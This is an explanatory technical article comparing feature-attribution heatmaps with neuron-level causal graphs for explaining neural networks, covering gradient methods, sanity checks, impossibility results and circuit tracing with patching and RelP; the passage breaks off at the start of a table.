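# Neuron-level causal graphs and heatmaps as explanations of neural networks: what each shows and what each leaves out

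## What are heatmaps and neuron-level causal graphs?

Heatmaps and neuron-level causal graphs are two ways to explain why a neural network gave a particular output. A heatmap, often called a saliency map or feature attribution, scores each part of one input by its influence on the output. In a photograph, the parts are pixels or regions, and the scores usually appear as colours over the image. In text, the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A causal graph shows how the network's internal units influence each other. Each node is a unit, and each arrow between two nodes (an edge) has a weight for how strongly one unit influences the other.

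Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A heatmap would explain this prediction only by showing how much each of the prompt's ten or so tokens mattered, with darker colours for those that mattered more. "Capital" and "Dallas" would probably be dark and "Fact" pale.

The graph for the same prompt shows steps between the prompt and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a group of units for Dallas that excites a group for Texas. A second path runs from units for the word "capital" to a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital city. Both paths lead to a group that promotes the word "Austin", and a more direct path operates alongside them. The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt. To check that the model used Texas as an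 intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas group and switched on the units that had represented California in a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The units in that graph belong to a second model, trained to imitate parts of Claude. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the Dallas question to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model, and used its own neurons as nodes. Their automatic procedure returned 257 neurons. By hand they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups that match the ones found in Claude. For five of the six groups, turning the group up or down changed the model's top answer. The resemblance is striking because the two models are quite different, but it rests on fewer than a tenth of the neurons that the tracing returned.

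### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers, and each layer contains many small units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. With ReLU, a common choice that turns negative sums into zero, the whole neuron is

*h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s the weights and *b* a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant, and after that they stay the same for every input. The result *h*, the neuron's activation, differs from one input to the next.

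The final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often explain an output's logit rather than its probability because the probability can also rise when the logits of other outputs fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

Both formats rely heavily on gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to some number in the network is the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes. If the gradient is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all inputs and all neurons, so they take little compute. However, they describe only the effects of small changes around the current input, and a network can behave quite differently under larger changes.

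Modern language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the total after layer *i* is

*r*⁽ⁱ⁾ = *r*⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + *a*⁽ⁱ⁾ + *m*⁽ⁱ⁾

where *a* comes from the layer's attention block and *m* from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from one token position to another, through several attention heads that work side by side. The MLP processes each position separately, and it is the part with neurons in it.

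In a language model, "neuron" means a unit in the middle of an MLP layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for places where the architecture makes individual coordinates special. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning, because one could scramble the coordinates, adjust the later weights to undo the scrambling, and have exactly the same model. This doesn't work in the middle of an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately.

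### Watching and intervening

Researchers can read every weight and activation of a trained model. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that they still cannot use this data to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. This is partly because observing activations reveals only correlations. A neuron that fires on every photograph of a dog may have little effect on the answer "dog", because later layers may not use its output or other neurons may carry the same information.

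To find out whether a neuron affects the output, one has to change it and see what happens. The basic method is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero or an average value, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the outputs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) did this for units that respond selectively to one class of image. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. Larger image classifiers gave much the same result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues later confirmed the result for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they ablated several units together. It also reports that in some language networks the selective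 units mattered more than the others. How often selectivity and importance go together is disputed, and looking at activations alone could not settle it.

Ablation also has difficulties, and the first is choosing what to replace a component's output with. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Setting the outputs of attention heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on a head's usual output. The researchers instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes the information about which name it is.

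A second difficulty is that networks can compensate for an ablated unit. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that normally do not copy the name to the output, but start doing so when the heads that usually copy it are disabled. Quanta Magazine calls the wider phenomenon "emergent self-repair". A small effect after an ablation can therefore mean either that the unit was not contributing or that other units replaced its contribution.

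Steering is a milder intervention that multiplies an activation by a chosen factor. Arora and colleagues used it to test their six groups. Interventions can also change the input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed, which produced a heatmap by experiment. Most heatmaps and causal graphs are computed from gradients, which only estimate what an intervention would do. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model.

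### Polysemantic neurons and learned features

A causal graph is easiest to read when each node stands for one thing. Some neurons come close to this. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) focuses on, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Another responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make graphs especially hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single edge between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually.

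The leading explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. This is possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far this toy result applies to real networks. At least one example from InceptionV1 suggests that real networks use superposition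 too. The layer after its car detector spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

Many researchers responded by no longer using neurons as nodes. They train a second model on the network's activations to reproduce either those activations (a sparse autoencoder) or the output of an MLP layer (a transcoder) as accurately as possible, with only a few of its units active at any moment. These units are learned features, and they often respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a place. The Claude 3.5 Haiku study used 30 million of them.

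Learned features are easier to read than neurons, but a graph of them describes a replacement model, a simplified stand-in for the network. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into error nodes that no one can interpret. Arora and colleagues give this as one reason to return to neurons, which are part of the network itself and need no error nodes.

### How the two formats developed

Heatmaps are the older format. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image by the gradient of the class score, a technique close to one Baehrens and colleagues used in 2010. Raw gradients produce speckled heatmaps. *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (Khakzar, 2023) describes the many methods that followed. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation passes a score back from layer to layer, and Integrated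 Gradients follows the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

Early work on causal graphs was in vision research, where Olah and colleagues identified circuits directly from the weights of InceptionV1. A circuit is a small part of the network that is supposed to account for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a language model in 2022, using 26 attention heads as nodes. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, presented attribution graphs, which are built from learned features. Each graph covers a single prompt.

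Researchers returned to neurons in 2026. In January, Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons yield circuits as small as those made of learned features. In April, the same group released *ADAG*, which automatically describes groups of nodes. In October, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* stated in its subtitle that many transcoder features "are neurons in disguise".

### Faithful, complete, understandable

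An explanation in either format can succeed or fail on three separate criteria: whether it matches what the network computes (faithfulness), whether it includes everything that mattered, and whether a person can follow it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something and will be wrong on some input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only test it through proxies, and the results vary across tasks and models.

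For circuits the usual proxy is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. A circuit can pass that test and still be missing something. Suppose it contains the heads that copy "Mary" to the output and omits their backups. It performs the task, yet cutting it out of the network does not stop the network from performing the task. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness, the demand that a circuit contain all the nodes the network uses, and their own circuit failed the hardest versions of the test. (The heatmap literature uses "completeness" for something else, the rule that the scores add up to the change in output. "Sum-to-output property" is a less confusing name for it.)

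The more a graph covers, the harder it is to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs by deleting weak nodes and edges, but the pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People made the Dallas diagram readable by grouping the nodes, naming the groups and leaving out most of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call such diagrams subjective simplifications, and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

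A readable explanation that makes sense is plausible, but people can easily mistake that for faithfulness, which means reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions, although none of the heatmaps reflected the model's reasoning. They worry most about settings like a courtroom, where a judge might take a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning. A milder form of this mistake has already occurred with images. According to Khakzar, early heatmap methods were accepted because they highlighted the object a person would look at, but later tests found that some of them were largely recovering edges in the picture,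 regardless of what the network had used.

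## What does a heatmap measure, and does it reflect the network?

The colours of a heatmap represent numbers, and what those numbers measure depends on the method. Some methods measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and others measure how much each part contributed to the output. Two heatmaps of the same prediction can therefore differ even if both are correct by their own definitions, so readers need to know which method produced a heatmap to interpret it.

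### Four formulas

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, list the common methods in one notation. Let *S* be the output to explain, usually the logit of one class, and let *x*ᵢ be the value of one input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The plain gradient is

score of *x*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

A gradient heatmap measures how sensitive the output is to each input. Suppose *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 100. The scores are 3 for *x*₁ and 0.1 for *x*₂, although *x*₂ contributes 10 of the output's total of 13.

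Gradient times input corrects for this by multiplying each gradient by the value of the input:

score of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

The scores are now 3 and 10, which are the exact contributions only because this model is linear. The method also gives any input with a value of zero a score of zero. If zero stands for black, the heatmap cannot mark the black pupil of an eye, however much the network relied on it.

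Integrated gradients needs a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input travelled:

score of *x*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ *g*ᵢ(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient for input *i* at a point on the line, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. This is the sum-to-output property. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input. (The derivation by Adebayo and colleagues has a stray factor of one half at this point, which would break the sum.)

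In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps. *Panoramic modelling of single-cell transcriptomes at scale with CellNet* (2026), which presents a model of gene activity in single cells, used 24 steps and then compared the total of the scores with the actual change in output. It treats this comparison only as a check on numerical accuracy. A good match means the steps were fine enough, but it is not evidence that the baseline was sensible or that the heatmap is faithful.

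Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps *A*₁, *A*₂, … of the last convolutional layer and gives each one a weight, the average gradient of *S* over all positions in that map. It then computes

heatmap = ReLU(*c*₁*A*₁ + *c*₂*A*₂ + …)

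where the *c*'s are the weights. A region scores highly if filters that favour the class responded there, and the ReLU removes regions that count against the class. These heatmaps are coarse. For a sign-language classifier in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the grid is 14 by 14 and each cell covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so the heatmap shows where the hand is but cannot separate the fingers.

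### Inputs that matter but have no gradient

A tiny network shows why anyone would bother with baselines:

*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The network adds its two inputs and caps the total at 1, like a diagnosis for which either of two symptoms is enough. When both inputs are 1, the ReLU's input is −1, so it outputs 0 and *y* is 1. A small change to either input leaves the ReLU's input negative, so *y* doesn't change and both gradients are zero, as is gradient times input. A heatmap from either method would be blank, although *y* would fall to 0 if both inputs were 0.

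Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) avoids this problem. At a point α along the line, both inputs equal α and the ReLU is applied to 1 − 2α. The gradient of *y* with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output change of 1.

Occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time, also returns zeros here, because *y* stays at 1 unless both inputs are removed. SHAP avoids this by adding the inputs in every order and averaging the effect of each. An input raises *y* by 1 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so SHAP gives each input 0.5, as integrated gradients does.

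The blank heatmap still correctly shows that small changes to the inputs don't affect the output. Scores of 0.5 each correctly divide the change in output from (0, 0) between the two inputs, but they are misleading if a reader takes them to mean that removing one input would halve the output.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients explains a difference between two outputs, so a new baseline changes what there is to explain. For the same network and the same input (1, 1), four baselines give these results:

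| Baseline (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Output at baseline | Change to explain | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the sum-to-output property, yet *x*₂ matters twice as much as *x*₁ in one row and half as much in the next. With the last baseline, no input matters. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one row. The choice depends on what would count as an absent input, which isn't obvious for many kinds of data. For example, a black image is a reasonable blank for photographs of objects on a white background, but a poor one for photographs of the night sky.

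The straight line is also a choice. If *x*₁ moves from 0 to 1 before *x*₂ starts to move, *x*₁ gets the whole score of 1 and *x*₂ gets nothing. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) tested two paths on a real model that uses genetic variants and brain scans. It compared the straight line with a path that follows people in the data, because the straight line passes through combinations of genes that nobody has. The two rankings of variants had a correlation of only 0.41 and shared 38 per cent of their top 100 variants. Gradients also varied more from step to step along the straight line, with a variance of 0.87 against 0.09. The straight-line scores probably included erratic behaviour by the network on inputs unlike any it had trained on.

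*WOMBAT* (2026) gives a more controlled example. It tests heatmap methods on molecular networks whose mechanisms are fully known, so it can check each heatmap against the true mechanism. Integrated gradients was unfaithful in some of these networks. At certain points on the integration path, a tiny change in one atom's activation spread through neighbouring atoms to the output. The resulting spike in the gradient added to the score of an atom that the mechanism did not use in that way.

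### Relevance propagation, pixel sets and tokens

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this down to the input. DeepLIFT works similarly but passes back differences from a baseline. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that standard versions of both methods are equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks with no bias terms and a baseline of zero.

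Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, extend occlusion from scoring single pixels to finding sets of pixels. They search for the smallest set that still produces the original class when everything else is masked, and for sets whose removal changes the class. The method needs no access to the network's internals and takes about six seconds per image. In a photograph of a ladybug, a small group of pixels was enough for the classifier to answer "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the photograph changed the answer to a young newt, although the classifier recognised the whole photograph as a ladybug. Evidently a pixel can help in one context and hurt in another, but a heatmap gives each pixel only one number.

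Heatmaps for language models need an extra step to give each token a single score, because the model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers and the gradient has one value for each. A common method, gradient times input, multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products. The output being explained is usually the logit of the next token, such as "Austin" in the Dallas example, so a long answer needs a separate heatmap for each of its tokens. For integrated gradients, people use a list of zeros or a padding token as the baseline, and neither resembles text that the model would normally read.

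One can also delete a token or replace it with a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) bases its definition of faithfulness on such changes. Scores are faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a particular kind of change to the input, and if the model has trained on inputs changed in that way. Plain gradients fail this standard for text because they describe a tiny change to a token's numbers, while a person testing the explanation will remove the whole word. The definition is useful because it makes faithfulness relative to a kind of change. Most tests that researchers run are less explicit about this.

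### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

The most common test removes pixels a few at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the network relies on the highest-scoring pixels, the probability should drop quickly. The speed is measured by the area under the probability curve, which is smaller for a faster drop. A companion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

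Deletion tests on two recent image classifiers gave opposite results for Grad-CAM. On the sign-language images, the area under the probability curve was 0.081 for deletion in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 for deletion in random order, so the probability fell about 2.6 times as fast with Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026) ran the test on a network that recognises diseases from photographs of leaves. There, Grad-CAM and a refinement of it did worse than random deletion, scoring 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225.

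*AgroVisNet* attributes this to the leaves filling most of the frame, so that plenty of diseased texture remains after the highlighted region is deleted. That would explain a slow collapse, but not why random deletion caused a faster one. Random deletion probably worked faster because it scatters holes over the whole leaf and damages the texture everywhere, while deletion in Grad-CAM's order removes one compact patch. If so, the test partly measured the effect of how the deleted pixels were arranged.

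A general weakness of deletion tests is that the network may change its answer because an image with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the image has lost evidence. Changing the filler from grey to black or to a blur can change the result, so these tests also depend on the choice of baseline.

Deletion also fails to distinguish between heatmaps that differ in substance. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), the network plans delivery routes and the heatmap scores the stops. Changing only the highest-scoring stop altered the network's next decision in about half of all steps, and this proportion varied by no more than 0.02 across plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Yet the three methods did not all rank the same family of inputs as most important, so their deletion scores give no reason to believe one ranking over another.

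In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around the problem of strange images. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. By this test, many popular methods, including integrated gradients, picked out important pixels no better than random choice. Some methods that combine the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image did better.

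Besides taking computing time, retraining creates a serious problem because the test no longer examines the original network. Suppose a network identifies a bird by its beak, though the feet would have served equally well. A faithful heatmap marks the beak. Once the beaks are removed from the training data, the new network learns to use the feet and is just as accurate, so the faithful heatmap scores badly. Retraining measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information that exists nowhere else in the image, not whether the original network used them.

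### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, working down from the output through 17 blocks, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on the result. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

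Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both experiments. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by guided backpropagation to get sharper detail, did the same. Both methods had been popular because their heatmaps look crisp, but the heatmaps also closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

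Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Randomising only the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it, and the correlation with the original scores dropped to about zero. But if one ignored the signs, as many heatmaps do, the correlation stayed high and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. This is because both methods multiply gradients by the input, so even a random gradient produces a picture with the shape of the input. In images of handwritten digits, the background is zero, so the product is always a picture of the digit.

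Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images had biased the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network may respond to the same pixels that a trained network needs to classify the image. Even a good method would then be expected to produce similar heatmaps for both. They built tasks where the right heatmap was known and differed from whatever stands out in the picture. In one, each image paired an object from one group of classes (such as an espresso) with an object from another (such as a baboon), and the label depended only on the first group. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both objects in the random network and only the espresso in the trained one. Plain gradients also passed.

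Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that a useful heatmap must depend on the network. Their results suggest that failing the test on ordinary photographs is weak evidence against a method, and that passing is only weak evidence for it. Passing rules out only methods that ignore the network. *AgroVisNet* supports the second point. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the weights, but they did worse than random order in the deletion test.

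Later repetitions reproduced parts of the original result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to random weights. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on more than 870,000 electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They tested 12 heatmap methods on nine diagnoses and trained ten networks per diagnosis that differed only in their random starting weights. When they randomised a network that detects atrial fibrillation, most methods' heatmaps lost all correlation with the originals. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, plain gradients and SmoothGrad kept some correlation, although the last two methods had passed the test on images. This was a single network, so the result does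 not overturn the earlier finding on gradients, but it suggests that a method that passes on photographs may not pass on other data.

The same study compared the methods with each other and across the ten networks. Heatmaps from closely related methods had correlations of up to 0.96, while those from different families of methods had little in common. For most methods, the average correlation between heatmaps of networks with different starting weights was between 0.41 and 0.65. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of the heartbeat. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82, but it was also one of the methods that kept some correlation after complete randomisation, so part of its consistency may come from the shape of the heartbeat rather than anything the networks learned.

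### Plausible genes from an untrained network

Doctors and biologists often judge a heatmap by whether it highlights things they already know to be relevant. *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) shows how little this can prove. In this study, a heatmap is a ranking of genes. The network uses the activity of 60,660 genes in a tumour sample to identify which of 33 types of cancer the tumour is, with 93.1 per cent accuracy.

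Gradient times input ranked well-known tissue markers highly, such as *KLK3*, a gene characteristic of the prostate. Grundy then checked the top genes against a database of gene sets that change together in experiments. They matched 54 of these sets, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes of similar activity. These matches do not by themselves show that the network learned real biology, because rankings from untrained networks also matched significantly more sets than random genes did, and the matches suited the tissue. The same was true of a ranking that used no network and just listed the most active genes. As with the handwritten digits, gradient times input multiplies by the input, so highly active genes rise to the top even if the gradients are noise, and the most active genes in a tissue are often the ones that make it that tissue. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*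 (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar false positives for several other kinds of explanation.

Replacing genes in the input separated the rankings better. Grundy replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each type of cancer and measured the fall in the classification margin, the lead of the correct type in logits:

| Source of the ranking | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
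| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Gradient times input, untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average gene activity, no network | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes of similar activity | less than 1 |

The trained network's rankings were clearly the best guide to what the classifier used, but the untrained network's ranking had about 70 per cent as much effect. A fall of 20 logits would therefore have looked impressive to anyone who compared it only with random genes. The plain gradient had passed the randomisation tests of 2018, but here it picked genes whose replacement made almost no difference. This is probably because it finds genes that the network would respond to if they changed, whether or not they are active in the sample.

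Grundy also found that the top genes varied a lot between networks with different random starting weights. Their sets of marker genes had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some instability of this kind is unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated, as the activities of many genes are. If two genes carry the same information, one accurate network may rely mainly on the first and another on the second. A method must then rank the genes differently for each network, be wrong about at least one network, or leave the two genes unranked.

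A faithful score can also mislead someone who reads it as a fact about the disease. Suppose one measurement contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first. The second measurement has no connection with the disease, but the model uses it, so a faithful heatmap will mark it as important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP among the methods that assign importance to such variables, and describes this as a failing. It is a failing for anyone trying to discover which genes are involved in cancer, but a method that hid the second measurement would be worse for someone who wants to know what the network does.

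### Which uses a theorem rules out

The tests so far concern particular networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general limit on what anyone can infer from certain heatmaps. The theorem covers methods that have the sum-to-output property and are linear, which means that if a model is the sum of two functions, the model's scores are the sums of the scores for those functions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists both properties among the standard requirements for a heatmap method. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

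The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a class of functions rich enough to include models that behave one way near the input and another way further from it. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, scores from such a method can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave if the input changed.

An example with a single input shows the main idea. Compare two small networks:

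*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*)

*g*(*x*) = 3 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

Both networks output 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the real input *x* = 1, so every method with the sum-to-output property gives *x* a score of exactly 1 in both. But if *x* rises slightly above 1, the output of *f* goes up and the output of *g* goes down, because *g* climbs to 1.5 at *x* = 0.5 and then declines. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the two networks. With linearity, a similar argument works for many inputs.

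Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a user who applies a rule to the scores to decide between two possibilities, such as "raising this input would raise the output" and "it would not". The rule has a worst-case rate of correct answers when the first possibility is true, and another when the second is true. Whatever the rule, these two rates add up to at most 1, and the user could get a total of 1 by tossing a coin.

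This undermines several common uses of integrated gradients and SHAP. One is predicting the effect of a change to the input. Another is recourse, advising people on what to change to get a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant whose income has a large negative score might conclude that a higher income would help, but the score does not justify that conclusion. A third use is deciding whether a model depends on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

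Despite the theorem, the scores remain a correct way to divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which lacks the sum-to-output property, and for small enough changes the gradient does give the direction in which the output will move. The theorem is also about the worst case. A user who knows that a network is nearly linear around the input can infer much more from its scores, and the gene study shows that heatmaps of a real network can carry some information about what it uses. Only experiments can settle how far typical networks are from the worst case.

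Heatmaps can also help researchers decide what to test. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used them to look for shortcuts, cases where a model predicts well for the wrong reason, and found possible ones that accuracy had not revealed. The conclusions depended on choosing informative baselines and suitable controls. A suspected shortcut still needs a direct check, for instance by removing the hospital's label from X-rays and running the model again.

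For many practical questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend going straight to testing the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a higher income would change a loan decision, one can raise the income in the application and run the model again. Each change takes one run. Testing takes much more computation when the answer may depend on combinations of inputs, because 20 inputs that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations.

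## How is a neuron-level causal graph built and scored?

Researchers can test a network's internal units in the same way as its inputs, by changing one and running the network again. Testing every unit this way is difficult because there are so many. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons at every token position and some 100 billion possible edges between them. For most recent graphs, researchers therefore use gradients to find the important units and directly test only those.

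Whatever the nodes are, researchers build the graph in roughly the same order. They choose an output to explain, score the nodes and edges, and cut the weak ones. They then label the rest and intervene on the network to check the graph.

### The output to explain

Building a graph starts with choosing a single number to work back from. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits for the next token. When a prompt has two clear alternatives, the difference between their logits is more specific. For example, a model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", so they used the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has".

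This choice affects which neurons appear in the graph. A neuron that raises both logits by 3, perhaps because the next word should be a verb, adds 6 to their sum but nothing to their difference. Using the difference therefore limits the graph to neurons that help distinguish plural from singular.

### Patching one unit at a time

The most direct way to score a node is activation patching. Researchers run the network on two similar prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. In the notation of Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, slightly simplified, the effect of a component *n* is

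effect of *n* = *m*(original prompt, with *n* patched) − *m*(original prompt)

where *m* is the output to explain. They average this over many pairs of prompts. In their experiments the original prompt resembles the sentence about Mary and John, and the other prompt swaps the roles of the two names. If patching a component moves the output towards the other name, that component carried information about which name to write.

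Patching avoids the problems of setting activations to zero, but it only detects components that behave differently on the two prompts. If a component is necessary for both prompts but behaves the same way on each, patching it has no effect.

Early researchers chose by hand which components to patch. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC. It works back from the output, tries removing each edge, and leaves out those whose removal hardly changes the result. Each edge it tests requires another run of the network. This is feasible for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but not for hundreds of thousands of neurons at each token position.

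### Estimating the effect with gradients

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

estimated effect of *n* = (*n* on the other prompt − *n* on the original prompt) × ∂*m*/∂*n*

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many components there are. Like other gradient-based methods, it can fail when the change in activation is large.

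Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts in eight language models. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.006). Their own method, relevance patching (RelP), reached a correlation of 0.956 with the same number of passes. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers.

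These figures are for whole layers, so they don't directly measure how well RelP ranks single neurons. RelP's advantage also varies between tests. In a benchmark Arora and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1, using attention heads and MLP layers as components, RelP and a plain gradient method both averaged an error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random choice. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes in their experiments and usually gave worse circuits than RelP.

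### What RelP changes

RelP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmap method that passes a score back from layer to layer. The network runs forwards as usual, so its activations and its answer stay the same. Only the backward pass changes. There, RelP treats some quantities as constants, fixed at the values they had on this prompt:

| Operation | What it does | Change in the backward pass |
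|---|---|---|
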